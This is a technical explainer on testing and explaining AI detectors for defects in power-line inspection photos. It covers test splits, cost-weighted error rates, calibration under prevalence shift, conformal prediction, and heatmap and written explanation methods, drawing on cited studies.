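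These figures don't isolate the effect of the overlap, because each split has its own test images. In a later split with 14 test towers instead of nine, ResNet-50 averaged 95%. The choice of test towers evidently affects the results a lot, so a utility should hold out many towers and repeat the test with a different selection. If it plans to use the detector in a new region, it should hold out a whole region.

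Choosing the threshold and other settings requires a third group of towers. The setting that scores best on the test images does so partly by luck, so its score there will be too high. Zhang and colleagues tried ResNet-50 at four image sizes on the test set and warn that the best-scoring size has this unfair advantage.

### Resolution and repeated training

Image-only classifiers usually shrink each picture to 224 by 224 pixels. InternVL instead cuts the picture into tiles, and on average it processed as many pixels as there are in a 768 by 768 image. This difference accounted for most of InternVL's lead in the seven-way test, where it scored 77.9% and ResNet-50 scored 57.4% at the small size. When retrained at 672 pixels, ResNet-50 scored 78.5%. InternVL's lead over Swin-T shrank from 23.7 points to 4.7.

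At 224 pixels, the image-only classifiers labelled most of the rusty parts as sound, presumably because too little detail was left to tell rust from shadow or an old surface. A shallow groove in a hook could vanish in the same way. More pixels didn't always help, since ResNet-50 did best at 448 pixels and worse at 896. Resolution also didn't explain all the differences between models. Qwen scored 89.1% and stayed ahead of InternVL even when both received pictures of the same size. A utility should ask what size a vendor's software processes photographs at, and test it at that size.

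The written instructions matter at least as much for vision-language models. Without the descriptions and the step-by-step guide to judging each defect, InternVL and Qwen both labelled almost everything as sound. A test therefore covers the model with one particular set of instructions, and the utility should repeat it whenever somebody edits them.

The same model trained on the same data can give different results because training involves random choices, which depend on a number called the seed. In the split with 14 test towers, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen and ResNet-50 with three seeds each. ResNet-50 scored 1.9 points higher than Qwen with one seed, 0.6 points lower with another, and 11.4 points higher with the third. None of these differences was statistically significant. Qwen's scores had a standard deviation of 6.2 points across seeds, compared with 0.5 for ResNet-50.

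The test contained only three images of torn parts, and Qwen's bad result came from getting two of them wrong with that seed. Because torn parts were one of the six conditions in Qwen's average, those two errors lowered the average by 11 points.

### Counting misses by defect type

The same thing happened on a larger scale in the original seven-way test. The table compares InternVL with Swin-T at 448 pixels. The last column shows how each condition affects InternVL's lead in the average.

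| Condition | Test images | InternVL correct | Swin-T correct | Effect on InternVL's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6,518 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.0 |
| Rust | 334 | 86.8% | 91.6% | −0.7 |
| General corrosion | 184 | 90.8% | 93.5% | −0.4 |
| Missing cap | 136 | 69.9% | 88.2% | −2.6 |
| Bird's nest | 103 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 0.0 |
| Torn part | 5 | 0% | 60% | −8.6 |
| Peeling paint | 4 | 100% | 0% | +14.3 |
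| Average of the seven | 7,284 | 77.9% | 75.9% | +2.0 |

InternVL has the higher average score, but Swin-T does as well or better on every condition except peeling paint. The two rarest conditions, peeling paint and torn parts, have only nine test images between them, yet peeling paint raises InternVL's lead by 14.3 points and torn parts lower it by 8.6. A utility that bought InternVL because of its average would get a model that overlooks or misnames 30% of missing caps, compared with 12% for Swin-T.

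The models do differ on peeling paint. The training set contained no examples of it, so Swin-T could not learn the label, while InternVL could work from the written instructions. Using written instructions might help with rare defects, but four pictures are far too few to establish how well it works.

The number of defects in a test limits how low a miss rate the test can demonstrate. If a detector misses none of them, a common rule is that the highest plausible miss rate (with 95% confidence) is three divided by the number of defects. A detector that finds all 30 worn hooks in a test could therefore still miss 10% of worn hooks in use. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to find every one of about 300 worn hooks, and few utilities will have pictures of that many.

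A utility can add old photographs of known defects to the test set to increase the number of defects in it. This is legitimate as long as the utility measures misses and false alarms separately, then recalculates the totals using the prevalence of defects in the field. However, defects from repair records are probably easier to detect than average, because somebody has already noticed them.

The test also needs a rule for when a box counts as a hit. The rule can set a minimum overlap between the model's box and the correct box, measured as the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Lewis reported scores for an entry in an insulator-defect competition, using mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that reflects both misses and false alarms. The entry scored 0.67 when the rule required 50% overlap, 0.59 at 80%, and 0.16 at 90%. The lenient rule is reasonable when a reviewer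 will look at the part anyway, because the reviewer can use a loosely placed box. Software that measures metal loss inside the box may need the strict rule.

Finally, the test has to cover the whole process. Zhang and colleagues used crops from boxes that people had drawn, so their models never had to find the component in a full photograph. If a utility's software fails to find 10% of worn hooks, and then classifies 10% of those it does find as sound, it misses 19% of worn hooks overall.

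### Why balanced accuracy hides the kind of error

Many studies summarise a detector by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defective parts it classifies as defective and the share of sound parts it classifies as sound. This stops a detector from scoring well just by classifying everything as sound. But it doesn't distinguish between errors with very different consequences.

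Three hypothetical detectors each have a balanced accuracy of 90%. The first misses 20% of the defects but never raises a false alarm. The second finds every defect but flags 20% of the sound parts. The third never gives a wrong answer but declines to judge 20% of the defective parts. Declining to judge a part and passing it to a person is called abstention, and it is safe only if the person inspects the part.

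Zhang and colleagues found that, before any training on the benchmark, the small model InternVL3.5-2B called none of the 766 defective items sound, so its miss rate was zero. But it abstained on 20% of them, about 154 items. If the utility's software treats an image without a flag as sound, all 154 become misses. The model also flagged 70% of the sound items, abstained on another 26%, and correctly cleared about 4%.

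After further training, the models never abstained, because no training item had "cannot judge" as its correct answer. A utility that wants a model to abstain on blurred or badly framed pictures would need to train it on such pictures labelled "cannot judge", or find another way to tell when the model is unsure.

To compare models with different kinds of error, the researchers put a cost on each kind. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost per item is:

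R = p × (C × m + A × d) + (1 − p) × (f + A × s)

Here p is the prevalence, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. The model abstains on a share d of the defective items and a share s of the sound ones. A miss counts as much as C false alarms, and an abstention as much as A false alarms.

If A is zero, a model can reduce its apparent cost just by abstaining. A person has to look at each item the model abstains on, so if a person also checks every flag, a realistic value of A may be close to 1.

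The ranking under this formula also depends strongly on prevalence. InternVL3.5-8B, a larger version of the small model, missed 63% of the defects before training but raised hardly any false alarms. In the two-way test, where 37.9% of the items are defective, the small model becomes a better choice than InternVL3.5-8B once a miss is 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, or 2.7 times if an abstention is as bad as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 1%, a miss would have to be about 109 times as bad, or 148 times with abstentions counted this way.

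Zhang and colleagues seem too quick to treat cost ratios that high as outside routine conditions, because missing a hook like the one that started the Camp Fire costs far more than reviewing 148 photographs unnecessarily. The better objection to the small model is that it clears almost no images, so the utility might as well have people review them all.

### A worked example with 10,000 images

In a hypothetical example, a utility has 10,000 images, each of one component, and 1% of the components are defective. Its detector misses 10% of the defects and wrongly flags 5% of the sound components. It therefore finds 90 defects, misses 10, and raises 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of its flags mark actual defects.

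If 37.9% of the components were defective, as in the benchmark, about 92% of the same detector's flags would be correct, even though the detector itself had not improved. A vendor who tests on a set with many defects can therefore truthfully report 92%, even if only 15% of the flags will be correct on the customer's own components.

Now the utility considers a lower threshold, at which the detector misses only 3% of the defects but flags 20% of the sound components.

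| | 1% defective, original threshold | 1% defective, lower threshold | 37.9% defective, original threshold | 37.9% defective, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 90 | 97 | 3,411 | 3,676 |
| Defects missed | 10 | 3 | 379 | 114 |
| False alarms | 495 | 1,980 | 311 | 1,242 |
| Share of flags that are real | 15% | 5% | 92% | 75% |

At 1% prevalence, the lower threshold finds seven more defects but raises 1,485 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than about 212 false alarms. At the benchmark's prevalence, that figure falls to about 3.5. Balanced accuracy is 92.5% at the original threshold and 88.5% at the lower one in both cases, because it does not depend on prevalence or on the relative harm of misses and false alarms.

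Whether 212 false alarms is a lot depends on who handles them. If a reviewer can dismiss each one at a desk in a minute, all 212 take about three and a half hours, and missing a badly worn hook is surely worse than losing half a day's work. If each one sends a crew up a tower, the lower threshold would be absurd for light contamination on an insulator. So it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each type of defect and to have a person dismiss false alarms before a crew drives out. The calculation assumes that reviewers stay careful when 19 out of 20 flags are wrong, which may not be true.

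Some projects choose the threshold without considering costs. Development Seed, which built a model for the World Bank to find high-voltage towers in map images, chose 0.31 because at that value the model came closest to finding every tower with no false alarms. This method gives roughly equal weight to a one-point change in the miss rate and in the false-alarm rate. In the example with 1% prevalence, one point of the miss rate is a single defect, while one point of the false-alarm rate is 99 sound components.

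### Calibrating the scores

A detector's scores often don't match the actual probability of a defect. A detector is calibrated if about 80% of the hooks that it scores at 0.8 really are worn, and likewise for other scores. Deep neural networks tend not to be calibrated after training. The most popular remedy, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a single number, chosen so that the resulting scores best fit the labels on images from outside the training set. This makes an overconfident model's scores more moderate without changing which label scores highest for each image.

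Calibrating a detector's scores with a single number doesn't correct for a later change in prevalence. Suppose a utility calibrates its detector on a set in which 37.9% of the hooks are worn, then uses it where 1% are. In the calibration set, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the hook is worn. But the odds that a randomly chosen hook is worn are about 60 times lower in the field. If worn hooks look the same in both places, and so do sound ones, the odds for that score fall to about 1 to 15, or a 6% chance that the hook is worn.

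In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested this on 30 medical image classification tasks. The scores became less reliable as the prevalence moved away from that of the development images, and temperature scaling wasn't enough to correct them. Thresholds tuned on the development images didn't transfer to the new prevalence either. Adding an adjustment for each class and weighting the classes by their expected prevalence kept calibration error close to zero.

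The method needs an estimate of the prevalence in the new setting, but no labelled images from it. Getting that estimate is still a problem for a utility, because nobody knows how many hooks are worn. Godau and colleagues also tested ratios of only up to 10 to 1 between the most common and rarest classes, while a 1% defect rate means a ratio of 99 to 1.

With calibrated scores, the threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is C times as bad, the detector should flag any part whose chance of being defective is above 1/(C + 1). The threshold is 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad and about 0.005 if it is 212 times as bad. A utility that leaves the threshold at 0.5 is treating a missed defect as no worse than a false alarm. The worn hook that scored 0.3 earlier would be flagged if a miss were more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

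### Using conformal prediction to decide what a person sees

Calibration improves the scores but doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. Conformal prediction methods do give a guarantee, under certain conditions. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) applies one of these methods, conformal risk control, to object detectors. The lead author works partly at the French railway company SNCF.

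The utility first sets aside n labelled images that the model hasn't learned from, called the calibration set. It defines a loss for each image, for example the share of the defects in it that the detector misses, which is always between 0 and 1. It also picks the average loss it is willing to accept, written α. Then it lowers the threshold until:

(total loss on the calibration images + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

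The extra 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next image. The method guarantees that the expected loss on a new image will be at most α. The guarantee holds for any detector, but a bad one may need a threshold so low that it flags nearly everything.

Suppose a utility has 199 photographs that each show one known defect, and its target miss rate is 5%. It can lower the threshold until the detector misses no more than nine of them, because (9 + 1)/200 = 5%. The utility must use only photographs with defects. If it used a random sample in which 1% of the images had a defect, and counted the loss on the others as zero, a detector that never flagged anything would have an average loss of about 1% and would meet the target.

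A related method compares the model's scores for each image with those of the calibration images to check whether the label "sound" is plausible and whether "defective" is. If only "sound" is plausible, the software releases the image without review. If only "defective" is, it raises a flag. If both labels are plausible, or neither is, the software abstains and a person decides.

The standard guarantee is that the correct label will be among the plausible ones for at least a chosen share of all images, say 90%. When defects are rare, this guarantees very little about how many of them the software will recognise. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the permitted error rate is α and the prevalence is π, the guarantee covers only a share 1 − α/π of the defective cases. At 1% prevalence and a permitted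 error rate of 10%, that share is zero, because the software could release every image as sound and still be right 99% of the time. To guarantee that it recognises 90% of the defects, the utility would have to set the permitted error rate at 0.1%.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the danger by testing models for identifying patients at high risk of dying, using records of 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. With one model, adjusting the scores for prevalence cut the share of patients who needed human review from 100% to 42.5%. The overall guarantee still held, at 91%, but the system now released 39% of the patients who went on to die. This failure would not have been visible from the workload and overall error rate alone.

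The remedy is to set a separate threshold for defective cases using only defective examples, but finding enough of them is difficult. With a permitted error rate of 10%, the method needs at least nine defective examples, and with 5% it needs 19. With fewer, it can't rule out "defective" for any image, so it releases none. At 1% prevalence, a utility would have to label about 1,900 randomly chosen images to get 19 defects, and it would need 19 of each type to guarantee the same error limit for each type. In the lung cancer study, separate thresholds reduced the wrongly released patients to 1.7% of those who died, but people had to review 95.6% of all cases.

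*Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé, 2026) proposes a compromise for rare groups. It uses a single threshold but gives errors on rare groups more weight when setting it. This limits the average error across the groups but not the error in each one, so the detector could still miss many worn hooks if it did well enough on everything else. The method was also very cautious in tests on two standard image datasets, neither of them an inspection dataset.

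### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee of conformal risk control assumes that the calibration images and the new images are independent draws from the same source. Inspection photographs don't fully meet this condition, even within one region. Two thousand photographs of 20 towers are much less informative than photographs of 2,000 towers, because the hooks on one tower share their age, paint and weather. Calibrating on a few images from each of many towers is safer. The guaranteed miss rate also doesn't count any wear that the labellers overlooked.

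A new region can invalidate the guarantee. Development Seed's tower-finding model did very well on held-out images from the same areas as its training images, but its performance dropped substantially when the company ran it across whole countries. The company thinks this happened because the training data covered only one small region in each country, about 1% of the total area.

A new camera can have the same effect, because it changes the sharpness and colour of every photograph. A new season can too, with snow on the crossarms or low sun that casts shadows that look like grooves. Storms and repairs change the prevalence. The formula does not account for any of these changes, so the software will keep applying the old threshold.

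Monitoring the scores can reveal that something has changed, such as when the detector suddenly flags twice as many hooks, but not necessarily the cause. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), changes in image characteristics and changes in prevalence can shift the scores in similar ways, but they need different remedies. For example, making a new camera's images look like the old one's does not address a real increase in worn hooks.

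Labelling some images from the new setting is a more reliable check. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends a small labelled sample when conditions have changed severely, and suggests tens of examples per class for calibration. Random photographs make it easy to measure false alarms, since 300 of them will contain nearly 300 sound components. But at 1% prevalence they will contain about three defects, far too few to measure a miss rate. The utility could search its repair records for known defects from the new region, or ask crews to photograph worn parts before replacing them. Until it has enough images of defects, people should keep reviewing the images that the detector doesn't flag.

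## How an explanation of a detection is produced

When a detector flags a possible defect, the software can attach an explanation for the reviewer. The methods for producing explanations differ a lot in what they compute, so this section follows one photograph through all of them. Suppose a drone has photographed an insulator string, a stack of glass or porcelain discs called shells, and one shell has a piece missing from its rim. The detector draws a box around that shell, labels it "broken" and gives it a score of 0.8.

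The faithfulness of an explanation is how well it reflects what the model used, and its plausibility is how well it matches what a person would point to. A heatmap centred on the missing piece is plausible, but it is faithful only if the missing piece raised the score. If a rusty cap beside it raised the score instead, a faithful heatmap would highlight the cap and look wrong to the reviewer.

### Class activation maps

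Many image models are convolutional networks, which pass a picture through layers that respond to patterns. Each layer produces a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers recording how strongly one pattern, such as a sharp curved edge, appears in each part of the picture. Class activation mapping combines the feature maps of a late layer into a heatmap.

The best-known version comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. Grad-CAM starts with the model's score y for one label, here "broken". For every cell of every feature map, it calculates the gradient, which is how much y would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over each map to get a weight for that map:

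w_k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

Here A_k(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and the sum runs over all Z cells. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σ w_k × A_k(i, j))

Finally, the software stretches this small grid to the size of the photograph and colours it. The reviewer sees a soft patch of colour over part of the string. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell is 16 pixels wide, so the patch will be larger than a small chip in the rim.

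Grad-CAM is fast because it runs the model forwards once and backwards only part of the way. *EIVE* (2026), which proposes a faster method, reports that Grad-CAM takes 0.16 seconds per object on the DETR detector.

Grad-CAM's averaging step can put the highlight in the wrong place. Suppose one feature map responds to sharp edges and has a value of 2 both at the broken rim and at a nearby bolt. The gradient is +3 at the rim, because an edge there raises the score for "broken", and −1 at the bolt, because an edge there lowers it. If the map had only these two cells, the average gradient would be 1 and both places would get a value of 2, so the bolt would look as important as the rim even though it lowered the score.

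Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, solve this by leaving out the average. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j) × A_k(i, j))

In the example, the rim now gets 6 and the bolt gets −2, which is set to zero. Draelos and Carin prove that the heatmap highlights only cells that raised the score, as long as the network ends in a single layer that computes the score as a weighted sum of all the cells and the method uses the feature maps just before that layer. In their tests on everyday photographs, Grad-CAM's patches were often bigger and rounder than HiResCAM's.

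The two methods give the same heatmap for networks that average each feature map before the final layer. ResNet-50, one of the classifiers in the State Grid test, normally does this, so a utility that uses it would gain nothing by switching methods.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score up among the pixels. A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which adds up inputs from the layer before it. The method gives the output neuron a relevance equal to the score. It then shares this relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed, and repeats the process layer by layer until it reaches the picture. In the basic rule, neuron j receives:

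R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / total input to k) × R_k

Here z_jk is what neuron j contributed to neuron k in the next layer, and R_k is the relevance of k. If k has a relevance of 0.8 and two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to it, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, so the values of all the pixels add up to the original score. The reviewer sees a heatmap with much finer detail than Grad-CAM's. The method needs one forward pass and one backward pass, so it should also take a fraction of a second.

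*XAI-guided Insulator Anomaly Detection for Imbalanced Datasets* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2024) applied this method to insulators. The study used a public dataset that labels each shell as healthy, broken or marked by flashover (an electric arc across its surface). Healthy shells outnumbered broken ones by about 10 to 1. One detector found each insulator string, the software cropped it from the photograph, and a second detector found the individual shells. A classifier then assessed each shell, and relevance propagation produced a heatmap for those classified as damaged.

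At first, the ResNet-50 classifier did worst on broken shells, the most dangerous condition. The researchers retrained its last layer on samples with roughly equal numbers of each condition and later discarded the blurriest photographs.

| Condition | Correct at first | After retraining | After also discarding blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 83.6% | 93.4% | 100% |
| Flashover pollution | 87.0% | 92.0% | 94.8% |
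| Healthy | 97.6% | 93.7% | 95.8% |

Retraining cut the share of broken shells the classifier got wrong from 16% to 7%, but raised the share of healthy shells it got wrong from 2.4% to 6.3%. On a real network, where nearly all shells are healthy, that would mean more than twice as many false alarms. The 100% in the last column excludes the blurred photographs, which somebody would have to retake or inspect by eye.

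Hoefler and colleagues scored the heatmaps by outlining the damage on each shell by hand and measuring what share of the most relevant pixels fell inside the outline. The share was 65% at first and 69% after retraining. Blurred photographs produced scattered heatmaps even when the label was right. In other cases the highlight was in the right place but the label was wrong, for example when the classifier labelled a broken shell as polluted. A reviewer should therefore check the label even when the highlight is well placed.

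The researchers also looked for the combination of network and propagation rule whose heatmaps overlapped most with the outlines, because they wanted heatmaps that people could understand. This is a reasonable aim for a tool that shows a crew where to look. But choosing by overlap selects for plausible heatmaps, so the 69% is not evidence that the heatmaps are faithful to how the network made its detections.

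### Covering parts of the image

Perturbation methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. The software hides part of the picture, runs the model again and records how the output changes. If the score for "broken" falls sharply whenever the rim is hidden, the rim was important to that score.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses random masks to find which parts of a photograph affect the model's score. The software draws a coarse grid, keeps or hides each square at random, and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph with soft edges, because hard edges can disturb the score. After running the model on thousands of masked copies, it averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the score high. In the resulting map, the bright areas are those that were usually visible when the score for "broken" stayed high.

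RISE works on classifiers, which return one set of scores per picture. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) extends it to detectors under the name D-RISE. After each masking, the software finds the box returned by the detector that is most similar to the original. Similarity is the overlap between the two boxes multiplied by the similarity of their label scores and, for some detectors, by a score for whether the box contains any object. If a mask covers only the sky, the detector will return almost the same box, and the similarity will be close to 1. If it covers the broken rim, the best match might overlap the original by 0.9 but have a label similarity of only 0.4, which gives a similarity of 0.36.

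The drawback is that all these runs take time. With 5,000 masks on a V100, a data-centre processor, D-RISE needed about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. *EIVE* reports 21 seconds per object on DETR, about 130 times as long as Grad-CAM. In the earlier example with 10,000 images, the detector raised 585 flags. At 70 seconds each, explaining them would take about 11 hours on one processor, compared with a minute and a half for Grad-CAM. That is far too slow if the reviewer is waiting, but it may be acceptable if the software prepares the heatmaps overnight.

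A utility that buys its detector from a vendor may not get access to the model's internal values, which Grad-CAM and relevance propagation need. D-RISE, a perturbation method, requires only the ability to submit pictures and receive boxes and scores. The utility can therefore run it without the vendor's help, although a vendor that charges per image would charge for thousands of masked copies. Perturbation methods also don't depend on a particular network's design, so they can serve as a control for methods that do. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE this way in a study of factory inspection.

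*PIEDet* (2026) points out that these heatmaps mark a region but generally don't show what concept the model recognised there. A bright patch on the rim could mean that the model detected a missing piece, a shadow or an edge.

### Why detectors are harder to explain than classifiers

A classifier given a picture of one shell returns a few scores, and the software explains the highest, whereas a detector given the whole photograph returns thousands of candidate boxes. In *Enhancing Safety and Reliability of Object Detection in Aerial Imagery*, a master's thesis done with the German Aerospace Center, Ben Hassine (2026) explains that the detector YOLOv11 produces 8,400 candidates for a picture of 640 by 640 pixels. They come from three grids, the finest for small objects. Each candidate has four numbers for its position and size and a score for every label. The software then drops the low-scoring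 boxes and the duplicates.

To explain why a detector flagged an insulator shell, the software has to select one candidate box and then one of that box's numbers, such as its score for "broken" or its width. The heatmap for the score can differ from the heatmap for the width. If a box cuts off the bottom half of an insulator string, a developer can request an explanation of its height alone. Grad-CAM and similar methods can explain a single number in this way, whereas D-RISE combines position and label in one similarity score.

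Gradients are also a poor basis for explanations in this kind of detector. Each candidate's score comes from a single cell of the final grid, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere else. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid, and according to Ben Hassine the result is noisy or meaningless. HiResCAM keeps the location, but its heatmap shrinks to a small blob near the middle of the box. Stretching the grid to the size of the photograph adds another error, because the area of the photograph that influences a cell is irregular and can be much larger than the cell's square.

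These problems are worse for small objects. The thesis uses 748 aerial photographs containing 215,986 labelled vehicles, and objects in such pictures may be only 20 to 100 pixels in size. A chipped insulator shell in a photograph of a whole tower may be no larger. At that size, an error of a few cells can move the highlight off the object entirely.

Ben Hassine's fix keeps HiResCAM's calculation but replaces the stretching step. For each cell with a nonzero value, the software maps how strongly every pixel of the photograph affects that cell, smooths the map and multiplies it by the cell's importance. It adds the cells' maps together, then combines the maps of all candidate boxes that substantially overlap the chosen one.

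The thesis compares the methods by restoring the pixels of a blurred image in order of importance, and by deleting them from the original in the same order. A faithful heatmap should make the detector's confidence rise quickly in the first case and fall quickly in the second. The score is the average confidence during restoring minus the average during deleting. (One row of the thesis gives the wrong differences for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, so the table uses recalculated ones.)

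| Method | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| HiResCAM | −0.17 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Ben Hassine's method | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| D-RISE | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| D-CLOSE (masks that follow the image's contours) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The new method matches the masking methods and, according to the thesis, is about ten times faster. However, three images of vehicles are too little evidence for choosing a method for power lines. The reason given for Grad-CAM's failure on this detector is more convincing than the scores, because it follows from how the detector works.

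The thesis also shows how a heatmap can help explain a miss. Ben Hassine ran D-RISE on a car that the detector had scored below its threshold of 0.25, and the heatmap suggested that a building in front of the car had lowered the score. When Ben Hassine blacked out the building, the detector found the car with a score of 0.51. A developer could use the same method to test, for example, whether the steelwork behind a broken shell caused the detector to miss it. But D-RISE needs a box to explain, so a person must find the missed shell first.

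The software usually rescales each heatmap so that its highest value is red and its lowest is blue. Every heatmap therefore has a red area, even if no part of the picture mattered much. Blue can mean that an area was unimportant or, when the score is low, that it reduced the score, and a reviewer can't tell which from the heatmap alone.

Hoefler and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by cropping each shell from the image and explaining a classifier instead of the detector. Their heatmaps can explain why the classifier labelled a shell broken, but not why the detector missed another shell in the earlier step.

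### Written reasons

A vision-language model can write that the shell is broken, that a piece is missing from its lower rim, and that a crew should replace it. *Power-LLaVA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is an early example built for transmission lines, and its design is typical. One part of the model divides the picture into patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A small connecting layer converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the picture and the question as one sequence and writes its answer one piece at a time, choosing a likely continuation each time.

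This process doesn't require the written reason to describe how the model reached its answer. The reason is more output from the same model, and it is likely to resemble the reasons in the training data. For Power-LLaVA, other models described 20,000 inspection photographs and marked the objects in them, and ChatGPT turned those descriptions into training conversations. Power-LLaVA answered 86.79% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly, about 17 more than OpenAI's GPT-4V, which scored 85.11%. GPT-4V had drafted the questions, and people then corrected them. The questions covered matters such as what a piece of equipment does and what hazards are near the cables, so the scores don't measure how well the model finds or explains defects.

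Two evaluations from 2026 come closer to an inspector's work. *Multi-Modal Agents for Power Distribution Defect Detection* (Quan, 2026) tested models on 26,803 images of distribution equipment with 31 types of defect. Without examples, most models named the right defect less than 10% of the time. With five examples of each type, the best reached 44%. The scoring was strict, counting an answer only if it contained the exact label. Because the images were private, Quan tested only models that met data-security rules, so stronger commercial models might do better.

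Quan then had the models grade each defect's severity using a standards document. They gave the right grade in only 32% to 43% of all cases, but in 90% to 93% of those where they had first recognised the defect correctly. Some of that gap may arise because obvious defects are also easier to grade, but it still suggests that the models can apply a written rule fairly well and fail mostly at recognising the defect. If a model mistakes a broken shell for a dirty one, it may apply the rule for dirt correctly and give the reviewer a coherent explanation based on the wrong defect.

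The models did even worse at giving advice and following up. When they had to carry out whole tasks, such as checking a location and sending an alert or a report, the best model succeeded 43% of the time and the worst 3%. Some models planned inspections of equipment that didn't exist.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Multimodal LLM-Enabled Cost-Effective Defect Grading of Power Transmission Equipment*, had more success with narrower tasks. They turned experts' grading rules into short checklists. For a bird's nest, the model has to say whether the picture shows an insulator, whether the nest is on the crossarm, and whether material hangs down and how far, giving a reason at each step. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 30 images per grade.

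| Task | Small model before training | Best commercial model | Small model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimping of clamps (2 grades) | 63.1% | 90.3% | 92.6% |
| Corrosion of fittings (3 grades) | 34.8% | 56.6% | 85.9% |
| Birds' nests (4 grades) | 30.6% | 53.8% | 77.0% |

The trained model takes about nine seconds per image. A checklist is easier to review than a paragraph because the reviewer can compare each answer with the photograph and see where the model went wrong.

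But the training reasons came from a commercial model that had been given the correct grade and had to produce steps leading to it. Experts checked the steps, so they should describe the picture accurately. The small model learned to imitate these justifications, but its grades don't necessarily depend on the steps it writes. In one of the paper's examples of a correct result, the model describes a nest as "relatively loose", which should lead to the grade "Major" under the checklist. It then gives the correct, lower grade and calls the same nest structurally stable.

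In some systems, the model that writes the explanation never receives the photograph. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (Malikussaid and Gohar, 2026) describes such a system for wind turbine blades. A detector finds the defects, and a language model writes the maintenance report from only the detector's labels, scores and box positions. Including the box positions reduced the share of the language model's sentences about location that contradicted the labelled images from 58% to 14%. In the complete system, which also looks up maintenance procedures, 89% of the recommendations could be traced to a procedure.

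These are real improvements to the reports, but they add no new evidence about the blade. If the detector mistakes a shadow for damage, the language model will describe the damage, its urgency and the repair. The automated grading wouldn't penalise this error, because it checked facts against the detector's output. A reviewer who sees a box and a matching paragraph may think two sources support the finding when there is only one. A utility should therefore ask the vendor whether the model that writes the text has access to the image.

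### Boxes, scores and comparison photographs

The reviewer of the broken shell may not need any of these methods. The table compares them with simpler aids. The times are approximate because they come from different models and computers.

| What the software shows | Extra computing time | Does it explain the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM or HiResCAM heatmap | Under a second | Partly, and poorly for some detectors |
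| Relevance propagation heatmap | Probably under a second | Partly, depending on the rule chosen |
| D-RISE heatmap | 20 seconds to 3 minutes | Yes, by showing which areas change the output |
| Written reason | About 9 seconds | Not reliably |
| Box and score | None | No, they are the model's output |
| Reference image of a sound part | Almost none | Usually not |
| Earlier photograph of the same part | Almost none | No |

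A plain box covers less of the image than a heatmap, which can hide the crack the reviewer needs to see. For a small part, a box with an enlarged view beside it is probably the most useful display. A score calibrated for the field adds the probability that the shell is broken, but it does not explain the detection.

A reference image of a sound part helps reviewers judge a detection, especially if they rarely see that model of insulator. The neighbouring shells on an insulator string often serve as a reference too, so the software should show the whole string as well as the single shell.

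Reference images can help models too. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-chat graded clamps correctly 51% of the time with the checklist alone and 90% with the checklist and reference images. On birds' nests, accuracy rose only from 40% to 45%. Showing the reviewer the same images would reveal what the model could use for comparison, but not how it used them. *PIEDet*, however, proposes a detector that learns typical examples, called prototypes, in training and compares each new picture with them. Displaying these prototypes does explain something about the model, because they are part of its calculation.

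An earlier photograph of the same shell can show whether anything has changed, which none of the other aids can do. A dark mark that looked the same three years ago is less worrying than one that has appeared since. The utility needs to have kept the old photograph, recorded which part it shows and taken it from a similar angle.

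## Testing whether an explanation can be trusted

A heatmap whose red patch falls exactly on the broken rim of an insulator shell is plausible, but it may not be faithful to what the detector used. A broken rim is a sharp edge, and some heatmap methods highlight sharp edges regardless of what the model has learned. The reviewer can't tell from the heatmap alone whether this has happened.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by comparing heatmaps with the output of an edge filter, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Some heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the filter's output. A utility therefore has to test faithfulness and plausibility separately.

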